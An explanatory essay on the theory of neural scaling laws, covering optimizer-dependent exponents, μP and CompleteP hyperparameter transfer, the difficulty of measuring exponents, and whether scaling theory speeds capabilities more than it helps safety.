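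The theory supplied the shape of the schedule but not the value of κ. A model-size exponent of 1/3 would suggest a b of 4/3 and a κ of 0.75, yet at 0.75 the advantage was below 20% at the largest scales and falling. Ferbach and colleagues found 0.85 by tuning, and it worked at every size. As an independent check on the shape, they let the weight on the average grow in proportion to t, searched for the best constant multiplier, and found that it fell with run length T as about T^(-0.83), which nearly matches the theoretical schedule. They call the role of κ in language models an open problem.

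Their main experiments used batches of about 65,000 tokens, compared with two million in the Pythia runs. Larger batches are less noisy, so by the same reasoning they should need less damping. With batches eight times larger, a κ of 0.75 did beat 0.85. ADANA performed badly on the smallest models at this larger batch size but improved steadily with scale. The team describes these tests as preliminary.

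Experimenters had already come close to this schedule without the theory. AdEMAMix, an earlier optimizer, added a long-memory average and gradually increased its weight as a rule of thumb. Ferbach and colleagues showed that this rule closely resembles their own when a builder scales its settings in a particular way. In their tests, AdEMAMix beat AdamW but fell behind ADANA at larger scales, though they set AdEMAMix's hyperparameters to match ADANA's instead of tuning them separately. The theory's main contribution was a rule for how the schedule should change as runs get longer, which is hard to learn from short runs.

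### Do optimizers change the exponent?

Two other theoretical studies disagree about what an optimizer can do. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, compared optimizers on random-feature models with up to 5,000 features. One was the natural gradient, which rescales each update so that the model learns weak patterns as fast as strong ones. On data with a spectrum they consider typical of language, the exponent for model size was 0.31 ± 0.02 with the natural gradient and 0.12 ± 0.07 with gradient descent. Doubling the number of features would therefore cut the loss by 19% instead of 8%. The exponent was 0.16 with a simplified version of AdamW and 0.31 with a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimizer that some builders now prefer.

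These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, while the natural gradient went directly to the exact solution. With more steps, gradient descent would have learned more of the weak patterns, so its low exponent is partly due to unfinished training.

Ramani and Jain didn't test language models, and the experiments they cite don't clearly support a higher exponent. In one, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank from about 1.4 times to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. In another, where the experimenters scaled the hyperparameters carefully, it stayed near 1.4 times as the models grew.

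In *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about data. They trained a single softmax layer to imitate a teacher and compared seven optimizers, including plain gradient descent, Adam and Muon. The team included Liu and Gore, who proposed the fixed exponents.

They split the loss into two parts. The first, L₁, shrinks as the model's scores spread out and its predictions become more certain. The second, L₂, is due to errors in the direction of the weights, which the noise in small batches keeps renewing. Raising the learning rate η reduces the first part but adds to the second. At a fixed batch size,

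L₁ ∝ (ηD)^(-p) and L₂ ∝ η^(2p)·D^(-q)

where p and q depend on the optimizer. The best learning rate keeps the two parts in proportion, so η^(3p) ∝ D^(q−p), and the loss is then

L ∝ D^(-(2p+q)/3)

They measured p = 0.35 and q = 0.33 for gradient descent, and p = 0.48 and q = 0.08 for Adam. Adam therefore makes the predictions certain sooner but is much slower to correct the direction of the weights. But for all seven optimizers, 2p + q was within a few percent of 1, as their theory predicts, so the tuned loss falls roughly as D^(-1/3). Measured directly, this exponent was 0.341 for both gradient descent and Adam. Learning-rate schedules of the kind builders use lowered the loss by 30% to 60% without changing the exponent.

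Ramani and Jain's result is compatible with this one, because they varied model size at a fixed number of steps, while Lee and colleagues varied data and tuned the learning rate. ADANA is harder to reconcile. If every well-tuned optimizer has a data exponent of 1/3, ADANA's advantage should eventually stop growing. But Lee and colleagues didn't test an optimizer whose memory grows, and their model has only one layer and no weight decay. Somebody could run ADANA in the same model with little compute.

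Lee and colleagues do expect an exponent above 1/3 when few examples in the data lie close to the boundary between two answers. This higher exponent should again be the same for every optimizer.

### Telling a steeper curve from a lower one

Measurements on language models haven't settled the question, because a small change in the exponent looks much like a change in the coefficient. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues report more than 250 training runs in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026), using five optimizers on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each optimizer. The table uses three of these fits, including one for Scion, a relative of Muon, to predict the loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens.

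| Optimizer | Irreducible loss | Model-size term | Data term | Total loss | Implied exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.11 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 2.57 | 0.21 |
| Muon | 1.90 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 2.53 | 0.16 |
| Scion | 1.80 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 2.57 | 0.14 |

These fits appear too unreliable to show that a builder who switched from AdamW to Muon would get worse returns to scale, which is what they imply if taken literally. The irreducible loss should depend on the text and not on the optimizer, but the fitted values for AdamW and Scion differ by 0.3. Each fit combines a lower irreducible loss with smaller exponents, or a higher one with larger exponents, and these combinations predict almost the same losses.

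The coefficients and exponents also compensate for each other. For example, raising A and α together changes the fit very little, because runs over a 30-fold range of model sizes determine the size of the term A/N^α near the middle of the range much better than its slope. When Volkova and colleagues refitted the AdamW runs, leaving out one run each time, they estimated A at about 5,000 with an uncertainty of 4,600.

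Their solution was to give all the optimizers the same exponents:

L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β

They estimate E, A, B, α and β from the AdamW runs. For every other optimizer, they fit only two constants, ρ_N and ρ_D. A ρ_D of 1.2, for example, would mean that each token used with that optimizer is worth 1.2 tokens used with AdamW. This law was more stable and extrapolated better than the separate fits. Builders can therefore describe models of this size without giving each optimizer its own exponents, though the result doesn't show that the exponents are equal, because the law assumes they are.

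Even when two recipes share the same irreducible loss, misestimating it can make a lower coefficient look like a higher exponent. Suppose both recipes have a true exponent of 1/6, and the new one has a 10% lower reducible loss at every scale. At the smallest amount of compute, the reducible loss is 1.5 for the old recipe and 1.35 for the new one. If a builder overestimates the irreducible loss by 0.1, the exponents measured over a hundredfold range of compute will be about 0.185 for the old recipe and 0.188 for the new one. The new recipe appears to scale better only because subtracting too much steepens the lower curve more.

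A builder can avoid this error by comparing how much compute the two recipes need to reach the same loss, which doesn't require an estimate of E. If the ratio of the two amounts grows with scale, that suggests a higher exponent, provided the builder has tuned both recipes equally well at every scale.

### A gain found mainly by experiment

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* makes this comparison for changes to the transformer itself. One change, the boundary operator, rescales the network's internal state between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group. Another, model growth, starts with a shallower network and copies its middle layers partway through training. The table shows how much more compute the baseline needed at each end of the range, and the increase in exponent this implies.

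| Change | Baseline | At 10^18 operations | At 10^20 operations | Implied increase in exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | Standard transformer | 1.08 times | 1.08 times | None |
| Boundary operator | Standard transformer | 1.12 times | 1.25 times | About 2.4% |
| Model growth | Same final network, without growth | 1.09 times | 1.16 times | About 1.3% |
| All three | Standard transformer | 1.30 times | 1.55 times | About 4% |

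A 4% increase would take an exponent of 1/6 to about 0.173. The growth in the boundary-operator model's advantage is harder to detect on its own. At an exponent of 1/6, the advantage in reducible loss widens from 1.4% to 2.4% over the range, a change of about 0.01 if the reducible loss is near 1. Poor tuning can easily hide an effect of this size. When the team trained the model with the standard transformer's settings, its loss rose by 0.0078 at one size and the improvement in the exponent disappeared, so they tuned each architecture separately.

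They also tested the fitted curve on a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the largest amount of compute used in the fit. Its final loss was 0.03 below the prediction. Based on the fitted curves, its advantage over a standard transformer is estimated at 1.8 times and projected to be 2.7 times at 10^25 operations. Both figures depend on extending the standard transformer's curve beyond the runs used to fit it.

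Theory guided this work only loosely. The team started from the idea that layers waste compute when they barely affect the prediction. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so they may not need their full depth early in training. In standard transformers, the later layers also change the internal state less and less. Builders make networks deeper as compute grows, so if both kinds of waste increase with depth, removing them should help larger models more.

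This reasoning suggested what to try, but it didn't predict the size of any gain. The team found by experiment how to divide the layers into groups, how many copies to make and when to add them (between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training). They present their explanations as hypotheses. One experiment supports the role of depth. When they made the models wider but not deeper, the boundary operator still helped, but its advantage no longer grew with scale.

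## Which results of deep learning theory have builders adopted?

Builders need to tune carefully when they scale up, as well as when they compare architectures. The best hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, can change with model size, and a very large model costs too much to train twice. Maximal update parameterization, or μP, addresses this problem and is the theoretical result people most often cite as useful. It is a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and learning rates so that the best hyperparameters stay nearly the same as the network gets wider.

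### Why the best learning rate changes with width

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers with hidden layers of 256 to 8,192 units. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range. The widest network trained very badly or not at all at the learning rate that was best for the narrowest one.

They explain the cause with a tiny linear network. It multiplies an input x by n numbers U_i, multiplies each result by another number V_i, and adds everything up:

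f(x) = (V₁U₁ + … + V_nU_n)·x = (V·U)·x

In the standard setup, each U_i starts with a typical size of 1 and each V_i with a typical size of 1/√n, which gives the output a moderate size at any width. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 replaces V with V + θU and U with U + θV, where θ depends on the error but not on the width. The output becomes

(V·U + θ·U·U + θ·V·V + θ²·V·U)·x

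U·U is a sum of n squares, where n is the network's width, so it is roughly equal to n. With θ = 0.1 and x = 1, a single step changes the output by about 10 at width 100 and about 1,000 at width 10,000.

Dividing the learning rate by n would prevent this, but it would nearly freeze the first layer, whose contribution to the change would shrink to about θ/n. A very wide network would then behave like the kernel models, with features that never change. μP treats the two layers differently. It starts each V_i at a typical size of 1/n, divides the learning rate of V by n and multiplies that of U by n. The change in the output is then approximately

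(θ/n)·U·U + nθ·V·V ≈ θ + θ

Both layers contribute equally, and the output changes by about 0.2 at either width.

The rules are different for Adam and AdamW, which make updates of about the same size whatever the size of the gradient. A hidden unit adds up n inputs, so small changes to all its weights can alter the sum by n times as much. Its learning rate therefore has to fall as 1/n. The embedding table looks up a row of numbers for each token rather than summing over n inputs, so its learning rate can stay constant.

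Settings carry over between widths because μP expresses them in units that don't depend on width. Suppose a builder adds n random numbers of typical size 1 and needs the best multiplier c for the sum. The sum grows as √n, so if the best c is 0.2 for 100 numbers, it is about 0.02 for 10,000. If the builder writes c as α/√n, the best α is 2 in both cases, so an experiment with 100 numbers is enough to find it.

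### Tuning a small model to train a large one

In the procedure that Yang and colleagues call μTransfer, the builder sets up the large model according to μP, finds the best settings for a smaller version of it, and copies them to the large model. This works for the learning rate and its schedule, momentum and the size of the initial weights, but not for settings that prevent memorization, such as weight decay. The theory covers only changes in width, although the team found that settings also carried over fairly well to different depths, batch sizes and lengths of training.

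In one test, the researchers tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The result beat the published scores for BERT-large, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training that model once. In another test, they copied settings from a 40-million-parameter model to the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They again beat the published results, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the main training run. Published results are fairly easy to beat, because the original builders may have tuned their models poorly. But the GPT-3 test did show that a model less than a hundredth of the size can supply good settings.

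Independent tests have mostly supported μTransfer. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that Lingle confirmed in extensive experiments that the method works, but found that some architectural choices interfere with it.

Some developers report using μP in their own training. *Summer-22B* (2026), a paper on a video model, describes carrying settings from models with 30 million parameters to ones with a billion, and from 1,000 training steps to 100,000, with minimal adjustment. Others are adapting μP to newer designs. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives rules for grouped-query attention, a memory-saving form of attention that was already common in large models. Most of the team work at an institute that develops foundation models or at Cerebras, an AI chip maker. They note that μP can be hard to derive for a new architecture, so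 builders who often change their designs may have to wait for the theory.

### Making networks deeper

Builders increase depth as well as width. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running internal state. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared rules of the form

new state = old state + L^(-α)·(output of the layer)

where L is the number of layers. If the outputs were independent, their sum would grow as √L, and an α of 1/2 would keep it steady. If they pointed in similar directions, the sum would grow as L, and α would have to be 1. Theorists disagreed about which value to use. Yang and other co-authors had argued that 1/2 works best in practice and that no value lets settings carry over across depths. Bordelon and colleagues had found that 1 allows better learning in very deep networks.

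Dey and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate and initial weights stayed the same as depth changed only when α was 1. They named this version CompleteP and attributed its advantage to every layer continuing to learn new features. With smaller α, layers in very deep networks come closer to making only small, nearly linear adjustments to what they started with.

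They also compared CompleteP with μP on models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At the largest size, CompleteP reached the same loss with 11.8% less compute when each model had its best shape, and with 34.4% less when both had 179 layers. CompleteP also gives builders more choice of shape, because a network only about ten times as wide as it is deep still performed close to the best. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had led many builders to use a width-to-depth ratio of about 100.

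It is unclear whether CompleteP also improves the scaling exponent. Ferbach and colleagues compiled published exponents for compute, including values from 0.051 to 0.056 for the study by Dey and colleagues. If the lower value belongs to μP and the higher to CompleteP, CompleteP's advantage should nearly double as compute rises several hundredfold across the models tested. But the advantage was only about 1.13-fold at the top of that range, so CompleteP would have had to be well behind μP at the bottom. Dey and colleagues fitted each curve to the best models at three sizes and left out the irreducible loss, so a gap of 0.005 is weak evidence for a higher exponent.

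### Why it works

Theorists still can't fully explain why μP works. The usual derivation assumes a network that is very wide compared with the number of training steps, but real runs have far more steps than units of width. It also assumes that the dataset stays the same size and that each update lines up perfectly with the activations it affects. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) point out in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* that none of these assumptions holds in practice. They also found that settings carry over only if training begins with a warmup, which the derivation ignores. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Hayou gave the first formal proof that the best learning rate carries over between widths, but it covers only linear networks.

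Kalra and Barkeshli looked for the cause by experiment. For a transformer trained with AdamW, they identified four differences between μP and a standard setup in which a single learning rate falls as 1/n, and they tested all 16 combinations.

| Setting | Standard setup | μP | Contribution to μP's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embedding table | Falls as 1/n | Constant | Nearly all of it |
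| Initial variance of the output layer | 1/n | 1/n² | Little, because warmup has a similar effect |
| Learning rate of the normalization layers | Falls as 1/n | Constant | Little |
| Divisor for attention scores, with heads of dimension d | √d | d | Little |

The hidden layers need a learning rate that falls as 1/n, where n is the network's width, but the standard setup gives the embedding table the same rate. Going from a width of 128 to 8,192 therefore cuts the embedding table's learning rate 64-fold needlessly. Kalra and Barkeshli restored that rate and left everything else unchanged. Training became much smoother, and settings carried over across widths about as well as with μP. When they lowered the embedding table's learning rate in a μP network, the instabilities came back.

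They also measured whether a mistake in the learning rate hurts performance more or less as a network widens. With μP, it hurt less. Builders need this because no small experiment finds the best learning rate exactly. Weight decay made the loss easier to predict from small models, but mistakes became more harmful when the dataset grew in proportion to the model.

### Competition from fitted rules

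A builder can also treat the learning rate as another quantity to fit. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, at several learning rates. All were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The best learning rate followed

η ∝ N^(-0.22)·D^(-0.35)

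This rule lowers the learning rate by about 40% for a model ten times larger and by about 55% for ten times more data. The original μP theory doesn't cover the effect of data, which is the larger of the two.

The team then trained two larger models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens to compare the fitted learning rate with settings from μTransfer. The fitted rate gave better test scores at both sizes. After a final phase of training on high-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with μTransfer. On a similar Chinese test, it scored 42.8% with the fitted rate and 40.6% with μTransfer.

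Zhou and colleagues also found a reason why μP might now matter less. One of its original purposes was to stop attention scores from growing out of control in wide models. Their models didn't have this problem even in the standard setup, because of an architectural change called QK-Norm, which normalizes the two sets of numbers that attention compares. When the team left the normalization out of the calculation, the growth reappeared.

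This is good evidence that a fit can replace μP, but not that it always does better. To apply μTransfer to these models, the team had to combine it with other researchers' rules for experts, weight decay and longer training, and any of these could have caused the poorer result. The fit also took a lot of compute. If the team tried all seven candidate learning rates at all four sizes, the search took about 90% as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter run, counting total parameters. The μTransfer experiments took a lot of compute too, since each run of the small model used about 7% as much as that large run.

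The two studies also seem to disagree about the embedding table. Zhou and colleagues tuned separate learning rates for the embedding table and three other parameter groups, and gained almost nothing over a single rate. Kalra and Barkeshli found that the embedding table's rate was crucial. QK-Norm or the narrower range of model sizes might explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

Mixture-of-experts models remain difficult for μP. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) tests transfer on such models, but only at widths of 128 to 512. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) calls reliable transfer an open problem for large models with many small experts, for example more than 128. Even theorists sometimes prefer an empirical fit. When Ferbach and colleagues tested ADANA, the optimizer they had developed from a solvable model, they chose the learning rates for their largest transformers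 by fitting a power law to the best rates for smaller ones.

### The dispute over useful theory

Simon and colleagues argue that theory is becoming useful, with μP as a leading example. They expect critics to object that the systems theorists understand are primitive compared with language models, and they reply that a theory of one part can help long before anyone has a theory of the whole. Besides μP, they mention scaling laws for dividing compute, methods for tracing a model's output back to its training examples, and optimizers inspired by theory. Other critics say that the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both. They also address people who expect AI to work out the theory by itself, replying that theory already helps and that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI.

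Scaling laws are a weak example on their list, since the ones that changed how builders divide compute were empirical fits. The rules for adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes are a better example. With plain gradient descent, a builder who doubles the batch size can double the learning rate and halve the number of steps, and training follows nearly the same path. Builders knew this as a rule of thumb, and theorists explained it by treating training as a continuous process with random noise. In 2022, Malladi and colleagues extended the argument to optimizers such as Adam, where the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size. A builder using Adam who quadruples the batch size should therefore double the learning rate.

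One reviewer of the paper was unconvinced and thought the field had mostly derived facts that experimenters already knew. The reviewer added that engineers had said in conversation that the theory didn't help them with language models. The reviewer accepted μP as an exception, but thought people could have found it by experiment or with a toy model.

A few days later the reviewer partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had credited μP to one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but now traced it to two older lines of research, both called mean-field theory. One described very wide two-layer networks whose features change during training. The other, from a team at Google Brain, calculated how signals pass through deep networks before training. Yang had worked with members of that team, and his theory extended both lines to deep networks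 during training. The reviewer concluded that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that were confirmed in practice, but still called μP the field's main, or only, concrete application.

The retraction gives more theorists credit for μP, but it doesn't settle whether builders needed them. The point about toy models is correct, since the small linear network above gives the right rules in a few lines of algebra. But a toy model is also theory, so if one is enough, builders still needed some theory, though not the more elaborate mathematics.

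The claim about experiments is harder to judge. Kalra and Barkeshli's result makes it more plausible, because an experimenter could have tried changing one learning rate. Dey and colleagues also mention empirical methods that normalize each layer's outputs and learning rates, which led to rules consistent with μP. But Kalra and Barkeshli knew which four settings to test because μP had already identified them. Someone starting without the theory would have had to guess how each setting should change with width. With only four settings and three possible powers of the width n for each, there are 81 combinations, and each one needs a search for the best learning rate at several widths. Builders had also been guessing the settings of large models from small ones for years, with mixed results.

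Experimenters would therefore probably have found something like μP eventually, but theory seems to have got them there sooner. Theory also helped where it should be most valuable, when small training runs are a poor guide to large ones. μP makes the results of small runs more reliable, though builders still need to do them. The case for theory is weaker for a builder today, who can choose between μP, a fitted rule and an architecture that is less sensitive to its settings.

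### What μP leaves unexplained

μP specifies how settings should change so that networks of different widths train in a similar way. Its derivation doesn't involve the dimension of the data, the spectrum of a kernel or the frequency of skills, and it would apply equally well if loss fell exponentially with width or stopped falling altogether. Kalra and Barkeshli assume in their analysis that the best loss follows a power law in width, and they estimate its exponent from training runs. The success of μP is therefore a reason to expect practical results from deep learning theory in general, but it isn't evidence for any of the explanations of scaling laws.

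μP can still make scaling laws more useful. If a builder tunes the small models well and the large ones badly, the loss falls too slowly and the fitted exponent is too low. Keeping every model close to its best settings removes this error, so a forecast from small runs is more trustworthy. μP may also change the true exponent, as Barkeshli and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggested, but its derivation gives no way to calculate by how much.

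## Is research into why scaling works safer than research into how to scale?

Research into why scaling works can also help builders make models more powerful. μP began as theory, and some builders now train their models with it. Several theorists of scaling say they hope for more results of that kind. This matters to the many people who worry about advanced AI and would like to understand neural networks without helping to make them more powerful. Explaining scaling laws looks like suitable work for them because it answers a scientific question and seldom involves training a large model.

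Barkeshli and colleagues want to know what sets the scaling exponents partly to learn how far they can be raised. Daniel Kunin, who wrote a paper with Simon and colleagues making the case for a theory of deep learning, said on a podcast about the paper that predicting exponents in advance would be "a huge win for developing more powerful systems". The mathematician Dan Murfet works on singular learning theory, an attempt to explain training through the geometry of the loss. In a forum comment, he listed larger scaling exponents among the theory's possible contributions to capabilities, but warned that it was not yet a theory of deep learning and might never become one.

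The podcast came from Imbue, an AI company that employs Simon as a research fellow and paid for the retreat where the paper began. Imbue says it funded the work because it expects a reliable theory to make AI systems "easier to build openly, and harder to monopolize". This is plausible where theory helps with tuning, because a small team can't afford many failed training runs. A higher exponent would have the opposite effect, because its advantage grows with scale, so the company with the most hardware would benefit most.

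### From explanation to instruction

Explanations are dangerous, the argument goes, because builders can use them to make better models, whatever the author intended. An explanation identifies what the exponent or the coefficients depend on. Builders control some of those things, and published results reach them.

Depending on the theory, the scaling exponent comes from the dimension of the data, the spectrum of a kernel, the frequency of skills, the correlations between distant words or the softmax function. These theories can't all be right about language models, and a wrong one would lead builders to work on something that makes no difference. But builders who can test ideas in small runs may still gain from a list of five possible causes, even if four turn out to be wrong.

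Builders can change some of these quantities more easily than others. No architecture search seems to have improved an exponent by lowering the dimension of the data, and few builders can choose how strongly distant words in the world's text are related. An optimizer is much easier to change. Ferbach and colleagues found in a solvable model that the optimizer's memory should grow during training, and they used this finding to build a working optimizer for transformers.

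A theory in which the exponents are fixed could still help builders improve scaling, even though it sounds safer because it implies that trying is pointless. Liu and Gore trace the exponent of 1/3 for data to softmax. Builders who keep softmax would then have little reason to try to improve that exponent, but more ambitious ones would have an obvious component to replace. Nobody has shown that a replacement would scale better.

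The route from theorists to builders is short. Barkeshli and colleagues did some of their work at a company that trains large models, so it could have reached builders without being published. Simon said on the Imbue podcast that large laboratories have big teams that measure how each hyperparameter should change with every other one, and that the company that does this best may have the better model after the next training run. When such a team finds a clean exponent, he said, a theorist can often explain it. He also said that builders used μP widely around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and that it is now part of how people think about scaling. This is a theorist's account of practice inside companies that publish little about it, but it suggests that useful theory reaches builders.

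Interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, has also led to design changes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention with many fundamental improvements. That study included work on attention sinks, tokens that receive a great deal of attention although they carry little information. The essay counts such improvements in interpretability's favour and calls for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. Someone who fears faster progress could cite the same cases as a reason for caution.

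The case that worried safety researchers most was H3, a language-model architecture whose designers tested their ideas on small tasks. Some of these tasks imitated induction heads, a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences that interpretability researchers had found in transformers. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recalls that people in AI safety saw H3 as an advance in capabilities that came from interpretability, but thinks it should change few minds in either direction. H3 didn't replace the transformer. According to the discussion, almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks fail. The exceptions include attention, skip connections and layer normalization, now standard parts of language models. Most insights may therefore lead nowhere while a few change the whole field, and it is hard to predict which.

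### A fit can change more than an explanation

The argument's last step, from explanation to better models, has been the weakest in practice, because experimenters usually found the improvements first. The largest documented change in how builders divide their compute between model size and training data came from the Chinchilla study, which fitted curves without explaining why loss follows a power law. A policy that restricted only theories of scaling would not have blocked that study.

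Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, a twofold reduction is equivalent to roughly eight months of ordinary progress.

| Result | Where it came from | Saving in compute | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's split between model size and data | Empirical fit | About 2 times, compared with Gopher's split | 8 months |
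| Boundary operator, model growth and more layers | Mainly experiment | 1.55 times at the largest scale compared | 5 months |
| ADANA, the optimizer with a growing memory | A solvable model, then tuning | Up to 1.4 times | 4 months |
| CompleteP, the rule for deeper networks | Theory and experiment together | 1.13 times at each model's best shape | 6 weeks |

These figures are useful only for comparing the sizes of the savings. The savings come from models of very different scales, they can't simply be added together, and Epoch AI's estimate already includes gains like these. The figures also don't measure how soon somebody else would have found the same thing. Still, the fit saved more than anything that theory helped to produce. By the same measure, still following Kaplan's law at a hundred times Gopher's budget would have set builders back by over two years of progress.

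The method behind a result is therefore a poor guide to its risk. The risk depends more on whether the result leads builders to do something they weren't already doing, how much they gain, and whether the gain grows with scale. Barkeshli and colleagues' finding that loss can follow a power law even when the data don't adds to our understanding but doesn't show builders what to change. Builders can use the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter directly to decide how much data to train a model on.

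Future theories could be different. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, said on the podcast that all this theoretical work might make training only 10% more efficient, which is worth about a month of ordinary progress. He also thought theorists might discover that builders had been "doing this totally wrong", and that a much better method would follow. Almost all the danger is in this second possibility, which the modest results so far can't rule out.

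### What safety could gain

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning could make AI safer by helping with regulation, interpretability and human oversight. They say governments will probably need some rules for AI, and that a technology nobody can clearly describe is difficult to regulate. Simon added on the podcast that people currently describe models by raw numbers, such as how many tokens they trained on or how many operations they use. He was not sure how central this should be to his own motivation.

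Suppose a rule applies to every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If the compute needed for the same performance falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a model just below the threshold will perform like one that would originally have needed nine times as much compute. Regulators therefore need to know how much performance a unit of compute yields and how fast that is changing. But they could learn this by comparing fitted curves for successive training recipes, so it is more a reason to measure scaling than to explain it.

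The case for interpretability depends more on theory. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature in a network corresponds to a direction in its activations, that only a few features are active at a time, that each mechanism sits in a particular part of the network, and that complicated mechanisms are built from simpler ones. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory could establish when these assumptions hold. If a feature involved in deception is not a single direction, someone inspecting the model by searching through directions will miss it and may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

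One part of scaling theory already overlaps with this work. Liu and Gore attribute much of the loss in narrow networks to superposition, which is also one of the main reasons features are hard to read. A better account of superposition could help inspectors separate features and help builders reduce interference between them.

Murfet thinks the safety value of explaining scaling laws depends on what causes them. He suspects they reflect a series of sudden reorganizations during training, each creating new internal structures such as concepts. If so, a theory of scaling would also explain what forms inside a network and when. If scaling laws instead come from how finely a network can divide a surface, or from how slowly softmax approaches certainty, explaining them may reveal very little about a model's concepts or aims. The theories with the best numerical support so far are closer to this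 second kind.

Simon and colleagues concede part of this. They compare their theory to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Their own field is the furthest of the three from the behaviour that safety researchers worry about.

### What a forecast of loss is worth

An explanation might also give earlier warning of dangerous abilities, but existing theories of average loss don't predict which abilities will appear. Suppose a skill helps to predict one token in a million, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 1% to nearly 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6, but the average loss falls by less than 0.000005. Fitted scaling laws usually have errors thousands of times larger. A model could therefore learn the skill without any visible change in its loss curve, and even an exact theory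 of the curve wouldn't help unless it also described the skills being learned. The quanta theory is an attempt to describe them, but nobody has produced the list of future skills needed for such a warning.

A forecast of average loss still has some value outside the labs. A government can use it to estimate how much better next year's models will be in general, and therefore how soon it needs new tests or rules. A theory that predicted where the power law would end or steepen would be more valuable, because fitted curves are least reliable there.

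Investors can use the same forecasts. Simon remarked in passing on the Imbue podcast that scaling laws are behind almost all of Silicon Valley's current activity. A company that plans a run with 100 times the compute of its last one wants to know what it will get. With an exponent of 1/6, the reducible loss falls by 54%. If the exponent could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.19, the loss could fall by 48% to 58%. A theory that confirmed the exponent would remove much of this uncertainty and make the large run a safer investment.

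A better forecast could also discourage investment, if it showed that returns were about to collapse. Whether better forecasts speed up AI development therefore depends on what they predict. Either way, the public would be warned by the same forecast that guided investors, and at the same time, unless a company kept it private. In that case, only the company would benefit.

### Publish, delay, or choose the question

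Interpretability researchers have argued about publication for years, and much of their debate applies to theories of scaling. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one participant argues that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, publishing a result speeds up interpretability much more. The commenter also thinks that learning theory in general carries little risk, because even people who are trying hard to get more out of training find it difficult, so others are unlikely to do it by accident.

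Neither argument fits scaling theory well. Builders are the most likely readers of a result about exponents, and there is no small community of safety researchers waiting to use it. Many scaling theorists are also trying to get more out of training, as Barkeshli and colleagues and Kunin say themselves.

Another commenter argues that no one can tell in advance which research is safe, because understanding a network helps people control it about as much as it helps them strengthen it, just as quantum mechanics made both reactors and bombs possible. Researchers would learn only years later which use came first. If this is true, today's theories are harmless because they are weak, and they will become dangerous at about the same time as they become useful for safety. Scaling theories have so far done too little for either purpose to confirm or refute this.

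Secrecy also has drawbacks. A commenter quotes someone who argues that interpretability tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small repairs. The person quoted would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if anyone could then look inside a model. A formula for an exponent is less like software than those tools are, but it also improves when outsiders check it. Besiroglu and colleagues could dispute the published Chinchilla constants only because the study was public. But their correction also helped builders, which makes the example awkward for someone who wants slower progress.

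*2018 Update*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the most deliberate policy of delay. The nonprofit was then studying the foundations of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It decided to keep most results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them, usually an expected safety benefit.

MIRI's explanation uses interval arithmetic and probability theory as examples. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which guarantees that rounding errors stay within known limits. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so an insight like this can be shared freely. Probability theory can't classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. An insight of that sort might lead to more powerful AI years later, in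 a way nobody could have predicted, so MIRI argued for long delays before sharing it.

Explanations of scaling exponents look more like probability theory, because they concern how efficiently a network learns. A method that only added reliable error bars to a forecast would be closer to interval arithmetic, though even that could reassure an investor.

MIRI expected the policy to have significant drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism and show donors what their money had paid for. Other researchers might waste time rediscovering the same results, and would have less time to build on whatever MIRI eventually released. But MIRI also reported that its researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about the consequences of every idea. It could also share a result with selected groups before making it public, or never make it public.

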